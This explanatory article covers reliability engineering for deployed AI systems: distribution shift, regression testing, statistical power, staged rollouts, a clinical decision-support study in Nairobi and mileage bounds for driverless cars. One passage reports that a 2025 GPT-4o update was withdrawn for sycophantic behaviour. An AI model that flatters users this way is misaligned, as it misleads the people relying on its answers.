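# Keeping deployed AI systems reliable through repeated testing and user feedback, and where this fails

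## What is meant by reliability, deployment and distribution shift?

Developers of AI systems test each version before release, monitor how it performs in use, and correct the faults they find. They took this practice from software engineering and now apply it to programs that read medical images, driving systems and large language models. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write code, and when connected to other software they can carry out tasks as "agents". In relying on tests, developers assume that a system will behave in use much as it did in testing. How far this is true depends on what reliability means and on how closely the test conditions match the conditions of use.

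Deployment is the use of a system by real users or on real cases, rather than in development. Developers first test a version, often on a fixed set of questions with known answers. They then release it, usually to a small share of users first, and observe errors and complaints. They correct what failed and test again, because a correction can break something that used to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair in the engineer's sense. They add that test evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, so developers have to test again after each repair.

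### Reliability and the operational profile

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, adopts a similar definition from an international standard. A reliability claim has to specify the probability, the required performance, the period or number of uses, and the conditions. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives an example for ordinary software: a probability of at least 0.995 that a program will run for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in a defined environment.

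Musa and Ackerman defined the environment using the operational profile, which lists the inputs and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. For a cash machine, that might be 80% withdrawals, 15% balance enquiries and 5% everything else. They told testers to pick test cases in those proportions.

For a system that handles separate requests, reliability can be calculated from the profile. Let P(x) be the share of requests that are of kind x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on a request of that kind. The probability of failure on the next request is then p = Σ P(x) f(x), the average of the failure rates weighted by how often each kind comes up. If requests are independent and nothing changes, the probability of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on 1% of requests has about a 37% chance of handling 100 of them without a failure.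 Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define the reliability of a language model this way, as failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks under a given profile. They limit the definition to tasks that each start in a fresh chat, because tasks that share a conversation's memory are not independent.

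Two people can therefore run the same program and experience different failure rates. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) concludes that developers should assess reliability for specified users. In Zhao's example, the developer of a customer-support assistant accepts a version for billing disputes only if the evidence shows with 95% confidence that the probability of a serious failure in one conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures include wrong billing guidance, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is settled. The threshold is hypothetical, but the criterion specifies the customers, the unit of use and the failures that count. Applying it also requires a person or program to judge whether each conversation failed, and those judgments can be wrong.

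### Capability and average accuracy

Capability is what a system can do at its best, so one success in many attempts is enough to prove it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what models can do and what they do every time. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. In every group, they could produce at least one right answer in 16 tries, but the probability that all 16 would be right averaged only 85.8%.

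If errors were spread evenly across the questions, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 85.8% does not predict performance in everyday use either.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents. They tested 15 models released over about two years and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but their reliability score rose only a little, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The score combines consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, and the agent's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong. The severity of failures is reported separately. They designed these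 measures to be independent of raw success. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², so an agent that fails every time gets the maximum consistency score, even though it is completely unreliable by the engineering definition. Agents can therefore fail less often than they used to without their reliability score rising.

Average accuracy, the share of right answers on a test set, is closer to reliability than capability is, but it weights each kind of input by its share of the test rather than its share of a user's work. Zhao cites a case from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work resembles the first test nine times in ten and the second the rest of the time should expect about 87% accuracy, while a user with an even split should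 expect about 73%. An average also counts an awkward phrase and a false statement about a customer's bill as one error each, unless the scorer weights them differently.

### The kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for an input and y for the right answer or the outcome that goes with it. P(x, y) records how often each pair occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution in the data used for training or testing and the same distribution in use:

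P_test(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A phone app that identifies trees may do well on summer photographs, and then in January users give it pictures of bare branches. The mix of pictures is new, but the correct label for any given picture is the same as before.

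In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, flu produces the same symptoms in winter as in summer, but more patients have it in winter. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients arrive with fever and a cough. If 5% of all patients have flu in summer, about 30% of those with these symptoms have it. If 30% of all patients have flu in winter, the figure rises to about 77%. A program that learned its probabilities from summer patients will miss cases in winter.

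In conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift, P(y | x) changes even if P(x) does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world, where the same article belongs under a different heading if the newspaper is in a different place. P(y | x) also changes under label shift, but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, whereas under conditional shift they change too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks conditional shift as the hardest kind to deal with, because the change comes from outside the system's training data and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

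Real shifts often combine more than one type. When a diagnostic program moves to a new hospital, the scanner may be different and the patients sicker at the same time. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions partly because the mathematics is manageable, and critics have found either one alone insufficient for common tasks.

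### A worked example

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that is right on 95% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones. The shop tests it on a set that is 90% routine:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

After release, half of the requests turn out to be routine:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

Only the mix of requests has changed, not the model or its accuracy on either kind of request. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this case as sub-population shift. It is also a covariate shift, because the right answer to each request is still the same. Customers notice failures more than they notice average accuracy, and the failure rate has risen from 8.5% to 22.5%. If requests are independent, the chance of ten in a row without a failure drops from about 41% to about 8%. The shop could have predicted all of this from its own test if it had reported the two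 kinds of request separately and known what mix to expect.

Suppose instead that customers send the original mix of requests, in the same words, but the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. If a tenth of the routine requests depend on the refund period and the assistant still answers "30 days", its accuracy falls from 91.5% to about 83%. This is a conditional shift, and counting request types would not reveal it. Rerunning the old test would not reveal it either, because the answer key still has the 30-day rule and the assistant would still score 91.5%.

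A system can also cause the shift that makes it less accurate. A navigation app that sends every driver down an empty road soon fills the road. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how Perdomo and colleagues formalised such cases in 2020. They replaced the single fixed distribution with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the shop, customers who get good answers to easy questions may start asking harder ones. If that reduces the share of routine questions from 90% to 70%, the assistant's accuracy drops to 84.5%. Retraining on the new data may not solve the problem because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the retrained model shifts the data again. Training on users' ratings can create this kind of loop.

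Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that what a user types next in an open-ended conversation depends on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies and the design of the interface. One can always write down a probability distribution over future inputs, but that gives no reason to think the actual inputs will follow it. Without such a reason, they hold, a benchmark average guarantees nothing about performance in the intended use. The operator of a narrow service such as billing support is in a better position because it can record which requests arrive and how often.

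### Shift without failure, and failure without shift

A change in the mix of inputs lowers a system's overall accuracy only when it increases the share of inputs that the system handles worse. If the shop's assistant had been right on 90% of both kinds of request, its accuracy would have stayed at 90% whatever the mix.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that classifies images of tissue as tumour or normal. Their reference data came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and they then tried the model on images from two more hospitals, each with a different scanner. By two common measures, the images from each new hospital were about 25 times as far from the reference data as ordinary samples of the reference data were. The model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random tumour image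 above a random normal one) fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. On a third measure, the images from the hospital where the model did well were about twice as far from the reference data as those from the other. This is one model on one type of task, but it shows that the size of a shift in the inputs does not always predict how much it harms performance.

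Other researchers now explicitly separate harmful shifts from benign ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) defines a harmful shift as one that increases a model's error in production, and notes that traditional detectors cannot distinguish the two kinds. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, accordingly score their detector on whether it catches harmful shifts and how often benign ones trigger it.

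A system can also fail in more ordinary ways, without any shift. If the shop's customers had matched the test exactly, the assistant would still have got 8.5% of their requests wrong. Some of those errors come and go between runs. Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness wherever a model's settings allowed it, and agents still succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another. The system can also get worse while its users' requests stay the same. A new version may lose a skill the old one had, or the order database may go down.

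## How does a cycle of testing, staged release and correction work?

Suppose the online shop wants its assistant to give shorter answers, so an engineer rewrites the instructions its language model receives at the start of every conversation. The new wording might also make the assistant leave out a refund deadline or answer before looking up the order. The shop therefore tests the new version in stages. It starts with tests that put no customers at risk but rely on someone's guess about what customers will ask. Later stages involve real customers, so any remaining faults affect them.

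OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT. The company runs offline evaluations, has experts try the model by hand, runs safety tests that can block a launch, and then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Other developers add stages or change the order.

### Offline evaluation and the regression suite

The engineer first runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests. Code grades the answers it can check against a known result, and a second language model grades the rest against written criteria. This is quick, but it can expose faults only on the kinds of request that someone thought to include.

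Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the model scored 95%. A low score can therefore block the release of a good version, and Anthropic's engineers read some of the transcripts before they trust a result.

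Part of the test set is a regression suite, which contains tasks the system already handles and should keep handling. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which teams can find in their bug reports and support queue. In its training material, Anthropic tells teams to write a test for every production incident and keep it in the suite permanently. For example, if the shop's assistant once promised a refund on a sale item that customers cannot return, that request goes into the suite, and every later version has to get it right. If a change lowers the pass rate, Anthropic has someone review the change before it goes any further.

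A regression suite is good at catching old faults that come back, but it gives little warning of new ones. It can also push a system too far in one direction if it tests only the cases where a behavior should occur. When Anthropic built tests for web search, it included questions that Claude should look up and questions it should answer from memory, because an agent tested only on the first kind might end up searching for almost everything.

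Blocking a release after any failed test is too strict for a system whose answers vary from run to run. If an assistant passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, its chance of passing all 50 in one run is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The rule would block nearly two thirds of releases that left the assistant's performance unchanged. A developer can rerun a failed task several times on both the old and new versions before calling the failure a regression.

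### Telling a regression from noise

For the rest of the test set, the shop compares average scores. Suppose the old version gets 85% of 150 items right. If the items are a random sample of what customers ask, the standard error of that score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/150) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 91%. A score of 82% for the new version would be weak evidence that anything had got worse.

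To work out how many items it needs, the shop has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of seeing a difference where none exists, usually 5%, which corresponds to the figure of 1.96. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, usually 80%, which corresponds to 0.84. If each version answers its own separate sample of items, the number needed to detect a fall from p₁ = 85% to p₂ = 82% is

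n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1476) / 0.03² ≈ 2,400 items per version

The shop can manage with far fewer if both versions answer the same items. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Let b be the share of items that only the new version gets right, and c the share that only the old version gets right. If 4% of answers improve and 7% get worse, then

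n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (c − b)²

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.04 + 0.07) / 0.03² ≈ 960 items

With only 150 shared items and the same rate of disagreement, the smallest fall the shop could detect with 80% power is about 7.6 points. The shop would miss a real three-point fall about four times in five. A result of "no significant regression" on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that the system has not got worse.

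Published comparisons often have the same weakness. *PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a test of 322 items in twelve languages. The top five systems trained in the paper disagreed on 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the test could detect differences of at least 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five was 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagreed on a quarter of the items would have to be 34 points apart for the test to distinguish them.

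Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Testing both models on the same items typically cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.15, but 11 of the 40 comparisons still had too few to resolve the gap between the models' scores. Results on items about the same subject also tend to be correlated, which makes a test less informative than its size suggests. On another test, with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to resolve, rising to 6 when Kotawala accounted for this correlation.

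### Testing by hand and with simulated customers

Next, people who know the product try the new version themselves. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch faults that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. A tester can notice that shorter answers sound curt to a customer whose parcel has gone missing, even if no test measures curtness. But a few testers can hold only a small number of conversations, and they may disagree about what they find. Their objections stop a release only if someone with authority acts on them. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update even though some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and withdrew it within days. The company has since committed to blocking launches because of such judgments, even when the A/B results look good.

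Developers can test an agent on many more conversations by having a language model play the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank did this for the agents that answer questions about customers' cards. A simulator called Snowglobe generated customers with different problems and writing styles, and each replied to the agent's latest message. When the agent used a tool, for example to look up a delivery, the simulator intercepted the request and returned a made-up result, so no test accessed a real account.

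To check the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that Nubank had already deployed. A language model graded both sets on the same five criteria. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The researchers call the correlation of 0.74 high, but with only four versions, a random ordering would put at least five of the six pairs of versions in the right order about one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote far too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

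Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor that handles more kinds of request. The first version handed customers to a human unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. The next three versions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%. The fifth reduced this to 16.0%, and Nubank put it into a live A/B test against the older agent. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 4.9 points. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of people who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.7 points.

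The new agent differed from the old one in much more than its simulated practice, so this test does not show how much the simulator contributed. Alcobaça and colleagues also do not report a live test of the three worse revisions, which would have shown whether the simulator's results for them were correct. They work at Nubank and at Guardrails AI, the company that makes Snowglobe.

In a second round, Nubank screened 29 configurations of models with downloadable weights in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The simulations exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for recognising tool calls in a model's output. The most promising candidate failed the information retrieval criterion 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Engineers revised the candidate's instructions before the live test, where it raised the share of sessions completed without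 a human by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

The mock tools left Nubank's real back-end systems untested, including their delays, the records they keep and the effects of real actions. In a simulation, an agent that orders a replacement card gets a clear confirmation, but a real system might create the order and then time out. If the agent tried again, the customer would get two cards. Nubank's engineers also had to keep the mock tools matched to the real ones, and this kind of integration took most of their effort.

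### Running silently beside the old version

The shop can now run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes live requests but customers see only the old version's answers. This tests the new version on requests that nobody thought to put in the test set, in their true proportions, and shows how fast it runs under a real load. The shop has to block any action the new version tries to take, or both versions could issue the same refund. If the new version crashes, replies slowly or gets a worse score from the graders, the change goes back to the engineer.

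Shadow mode cannot show how customers would react to the new version, because they see only the old version's answers. If the new version leaves out the refund deadline, a customer might ask for it or give up, but the customer's next message won't show which. Replaying recorded conversations with an unreleased model has the same problem.

### The A/B test and the staged rollout

In an A/B test, customers do react to the new version, so the shop can measure the outcomes it cares about, such as whether they solve their problem or come back the next day with the same one. Because the shop assigns customers to the old or new version at random, a sale or a postal strike affects both groups equally, and a lasting difference between the groups is evidence that the change had an effect. Anthropic notes that A/B tests can take days or weeks and reveal little about why a metric changed. They also miss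 harms that the chosen metrics don't measure and harms too rare to appear in the sample.

Shops often track many metrics at once, which produces false alarms. If the new version is no different from the old one and the shop checks 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance that at least one appears to have got worse is about 40%. A simple correction divides the significance level by the number of metrics, which here gives 0.25%. But the sample needed to detect a fall from 85% to 82% then grows from 2,400 customers per version to about 4,600. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference also produces false alarms, and in Kotawala's analysis a correction for continuous checking roughly doubled the threshold that a difference had to pass. The shop can reduce the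 need for both corrections by choosing one or two metrics and an end date in advance.

A staged rollout has the narrower purpose of checking for harm. The shop gives the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, and checks before each increase. Engineers call the first step a canary release, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The same software can run canary releases and A/B tests, but *Canary Release* advises developers not to treat them as the same thing. According to Spotify, developers look for crashes, error spikes and slow responses at the 1% stage, and a few hours to a day is usually enough.

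Sample sizes explain the difference. Suppose the shop handles 50,000 conversations a day, so a 1% release covers 500. The shop compares these with all its other conversations, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect a rise in crashes from 1% to 5%, it needs about 230 conversations on the new version, which takes half a day. To detect a fall in solved problems from 85% to 84%, it needs about 10,600, which takes three weeks. If half of all customers had the new version, the shop could detect the same fall in under a day, but half its customers would get the worse service in the meantime.

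Uber says its engineers need at least 18,000 users across the two groups to be 90% confident that a typical metric for its app, with an average of about 0.8, has not worsened by more than 3%.

Google's *Canarying Releases* calls for a way to judge whether a change is good or bad, and a release process that uses the verdict. Google's own system, described in ACM Queue (2018), compares the canary with a control group and tests whether it is meaningfully worse. It does not test whether the service is healthy in absolute terms, so a failure that affects both groups equally would not count against the new version. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. That estimate is for conventional software, whose failures are often easier to detect than a wrong answer in fluent prose.

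### Waiting, then approval or rollback

Some faults take time to appear. A customer who hears the wrong refund deadline may not find out for two weeks, and a fault in how the assistant resumes old conversations affects nobody until customers return to them. The shop therefore holds the release at one level for a set time, called a soak period, before expanding it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promises soak periods for any change that might make its coding agent less intelligent. This followed a case in which a new instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop. A soak period will still miss faults that take longer to appear or that customers never notice.

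If complaints cluster or a metric crosses its limit, the shop returns customers to the old version. Uber's rollout system can do this automatically. A rollback is not always instant, and OpenAI's in April 2025 took about 24 hours. It also cannot undo wrong advice that a customer has already followed. If the new version has changed how the shop stores its orders, the old version may be unable to read them, so the engineer needs to test the rollback before the release.

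If the change passes, someone approves it for all customers, and it becomes the version the next change has to match. Failures found along the way go into the regression suite.

### Evidence from clinics in Nairobi

Researchers have studied one such cycle in detail at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician makes every decision. Clinicians had to click a button to open an earlier version and used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run automatically.

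In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the release of Penda's AI decision support tool at 15 clinics from January to April 2025, over 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, which recorded the warnings they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

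In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as those who could not see them. Penda's staff sat in with clinicians and found that the tool's advice arrived too late when many people used it at once, a fault earlier testing had missed. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. After complaints from clinicians, Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics could not perform. From March, colleagues and managers coached clinicians and showed them how often they left warnings unresolved. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the other group.

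The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, relative to those without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

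The second column is good evidence that the tool reduced errors in the written record. There is weaker evidence that the changes made the tool work better. Penda randomly assigned clinicians but not months, so clinicians might have improved over time because they got used to the tool, even without coaching. Judging by the published intervals, only the improvement in history-taking between the two periods is significant at the 5% level, and only just. Penda also repaired the tool and began coaching within a few weeks of each other, so the study cannot separate their effects. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

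In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool helped patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and analysed the outcomes of 9,347 patients after 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the tool group as better. Clinicians in the control group identified more patients as at risk of diabetes (p = 0.023), but this was one of many secondary measures and the researchers did not correct for the number of measures, so the difference could easily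 be due to chance.

This time nobody encouraged clinicians to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, experts judged 92% to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only about a fifth. The coaching may have accounted for part of the earlier benefit, but no study has compared the tool with and without coaching.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but their best estimate of the real effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group by the formula for independent samples, or about 16,200 with the trial's allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

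## How much reliability can testing and fixing demonstrate?

Even the later trial in Nairobi was too small to measure a change of half a percentage point. Developers often want to claim much more, for instance that a system has a serious failure less than once in a million uses. They can support such a claim by showing that failures are becoming rarer as they find and fix them, or that the system has run for a long time without failing. Neither argument comes close to demonstrating the reliability people expect of aircraft or cars unless the developer already had good reason to think the system was safe.

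### Run, fail, fix, run again

Software engineers use reliability growth models to measure progress during debugging. They run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. The model estimates the mean time to the next failure from the lengths of these runs, so the estimate rises if the runs get longer.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied one of these models to test data from a command and control system. The table shows three of the paper's ten estimates, with both times in the same units of running time.

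| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 |

The estimated mean time to failure rose to 3.6 times its starting value, while total test time rose to nearly 12 times its starting value. Each extra unit of mean time to failure took about 70 units of testing between the 40th and 80th failures, and about 95 between the 80th and 130th.

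Gains get more expensive because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. If fault i causes failures at a rate λᵢ, the chance that it has not appeared after a test of length t is e^(−λᵢt). If every fix works, the expected failure rate that remains is

Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt)

Suppose a program has one fault that appears every 100 hours on average and another that appears every 10,000. After 1,000 hours of testing, the tester has almost certainly fixed the frequent fault, which raises the mean time to failure from 99 hours to 10,000. The tester has only about a 10% chance of having found the rare fault. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 23,000 hours of testing.

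Real programs can contain many rare faults. In a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite the same study but put the share at over 60%. On either figure, the number of bugs fixed is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars, which developers often test on difficult scenarios they have selected or generated. Such a test may find many faults that almost never matter on the road, while ordinary driving tends to expose the ones that do. They conclude that neither scenario testing nor ordinary driving is always the better method.

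A reliability growth model gives a sound estimate only if the test cases follow the operational profile, meaning that each kind of input is as frequent in testing as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They also found that no single model was accurate for every program, so engineers have to try several and see which best predicts their program's failures.

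The other condition is that fixes add no new faults. Most growth models assume perfect fixes, or average out the bad ones, but one bad fix can do unlimited damage. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. They cite evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of fixes, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn that repairs to a machine learning system may likewise make its failure rate rise and fall without any lasting improvement.

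### The bound from failure-free testing

A system that fails with probability p on each independent trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer therefore needs about 3 million uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million uses in all. Modest targets require far fewer. The billing assistant that had to keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations would pass after 119 conversations without a serious failure.

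The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the system meets the target.

Only conversations in which someone would have noticed a failure count towards the bound. The online shop, with 50,000 conversations a day, would handle 3 million in 60 days, and a popular language model may do so much faster. But if the shop's staff can check 500 conversations a day, checking 3 million will take them more than 16 years. If they recognise only half of the failures they look at, the bound doubles to 6/n. The shop also can't change the assistant until the checking is done, because a new version starts a new count.

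Simulation makes long tests more practical, but the tester has to trust the simulator. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now about the equipment that runs the test and the "oracle" that decides whether each result is correct. A language model that grades another model's answers is an oracle in this sense, and its mistakes limit how much reliability even a billion test conversations can demonstrate.

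### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With p set to that rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the bound requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

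That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)². At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only about an even chance of showing it.

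Several million miles of driving can provide some evidence about a driverless fleet's injury rate but almost none about its death rate. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, 2023) compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, drivers at the human average would cause about 0.08 deaths, so the chance of seeing none is about 93%. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have a 46% chance of causing none. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate a rate at least as low as the human one.

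A later comparison by the IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers, covered Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to the trade group NetChoice, the cars had 68% fewer crashes that must be reported to the police than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. This is good evidence that the cars were safer in those cities on those measures. It also gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, but fatal crashes may not fall by the same proportion.

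The human crash rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock put it at 190 crashes per 100 million miles counting only reported crashes, and 382 including an estimate of unreported ones. Kusano notes that since 2021, US regulators have required developers to report crashes under a different standard from the one behind police records. A fair comparison first has to put both sets of crashes on the same standard.

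Developers of a new self-driving car cannot test it over hundreds of millions of miles before release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma, in which uncertainty about the car's safety is a reason not to deploy it, but only large-scale deployment can resolve that uncertainty.

### How long will a clean record last?

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure will go on doing so. They assumed a constant failure rate and treated the unknown rate as something an observer has beliefs about. In this Bayesian approach, the observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. Their prior has two parameters, a and b. The observer's average estimate of the rate is a/b, as if they had already seen a failures in b hours. After t₀ hours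 with no failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

For an observer who knows nothing in advance, Littlewood and Strigini set a = 1 and b = 0, which gives

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another 100 hours is 91%, another 1,000 is 50%, and another 9,000 is 10%.

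For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would need to see the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini also considered a requirement of an even chance of lasting a million hours, when the tester has time for only 1,000. The observer would have to almost believe that the system meets this requirement before testing begins, because the test adds so little evidence.

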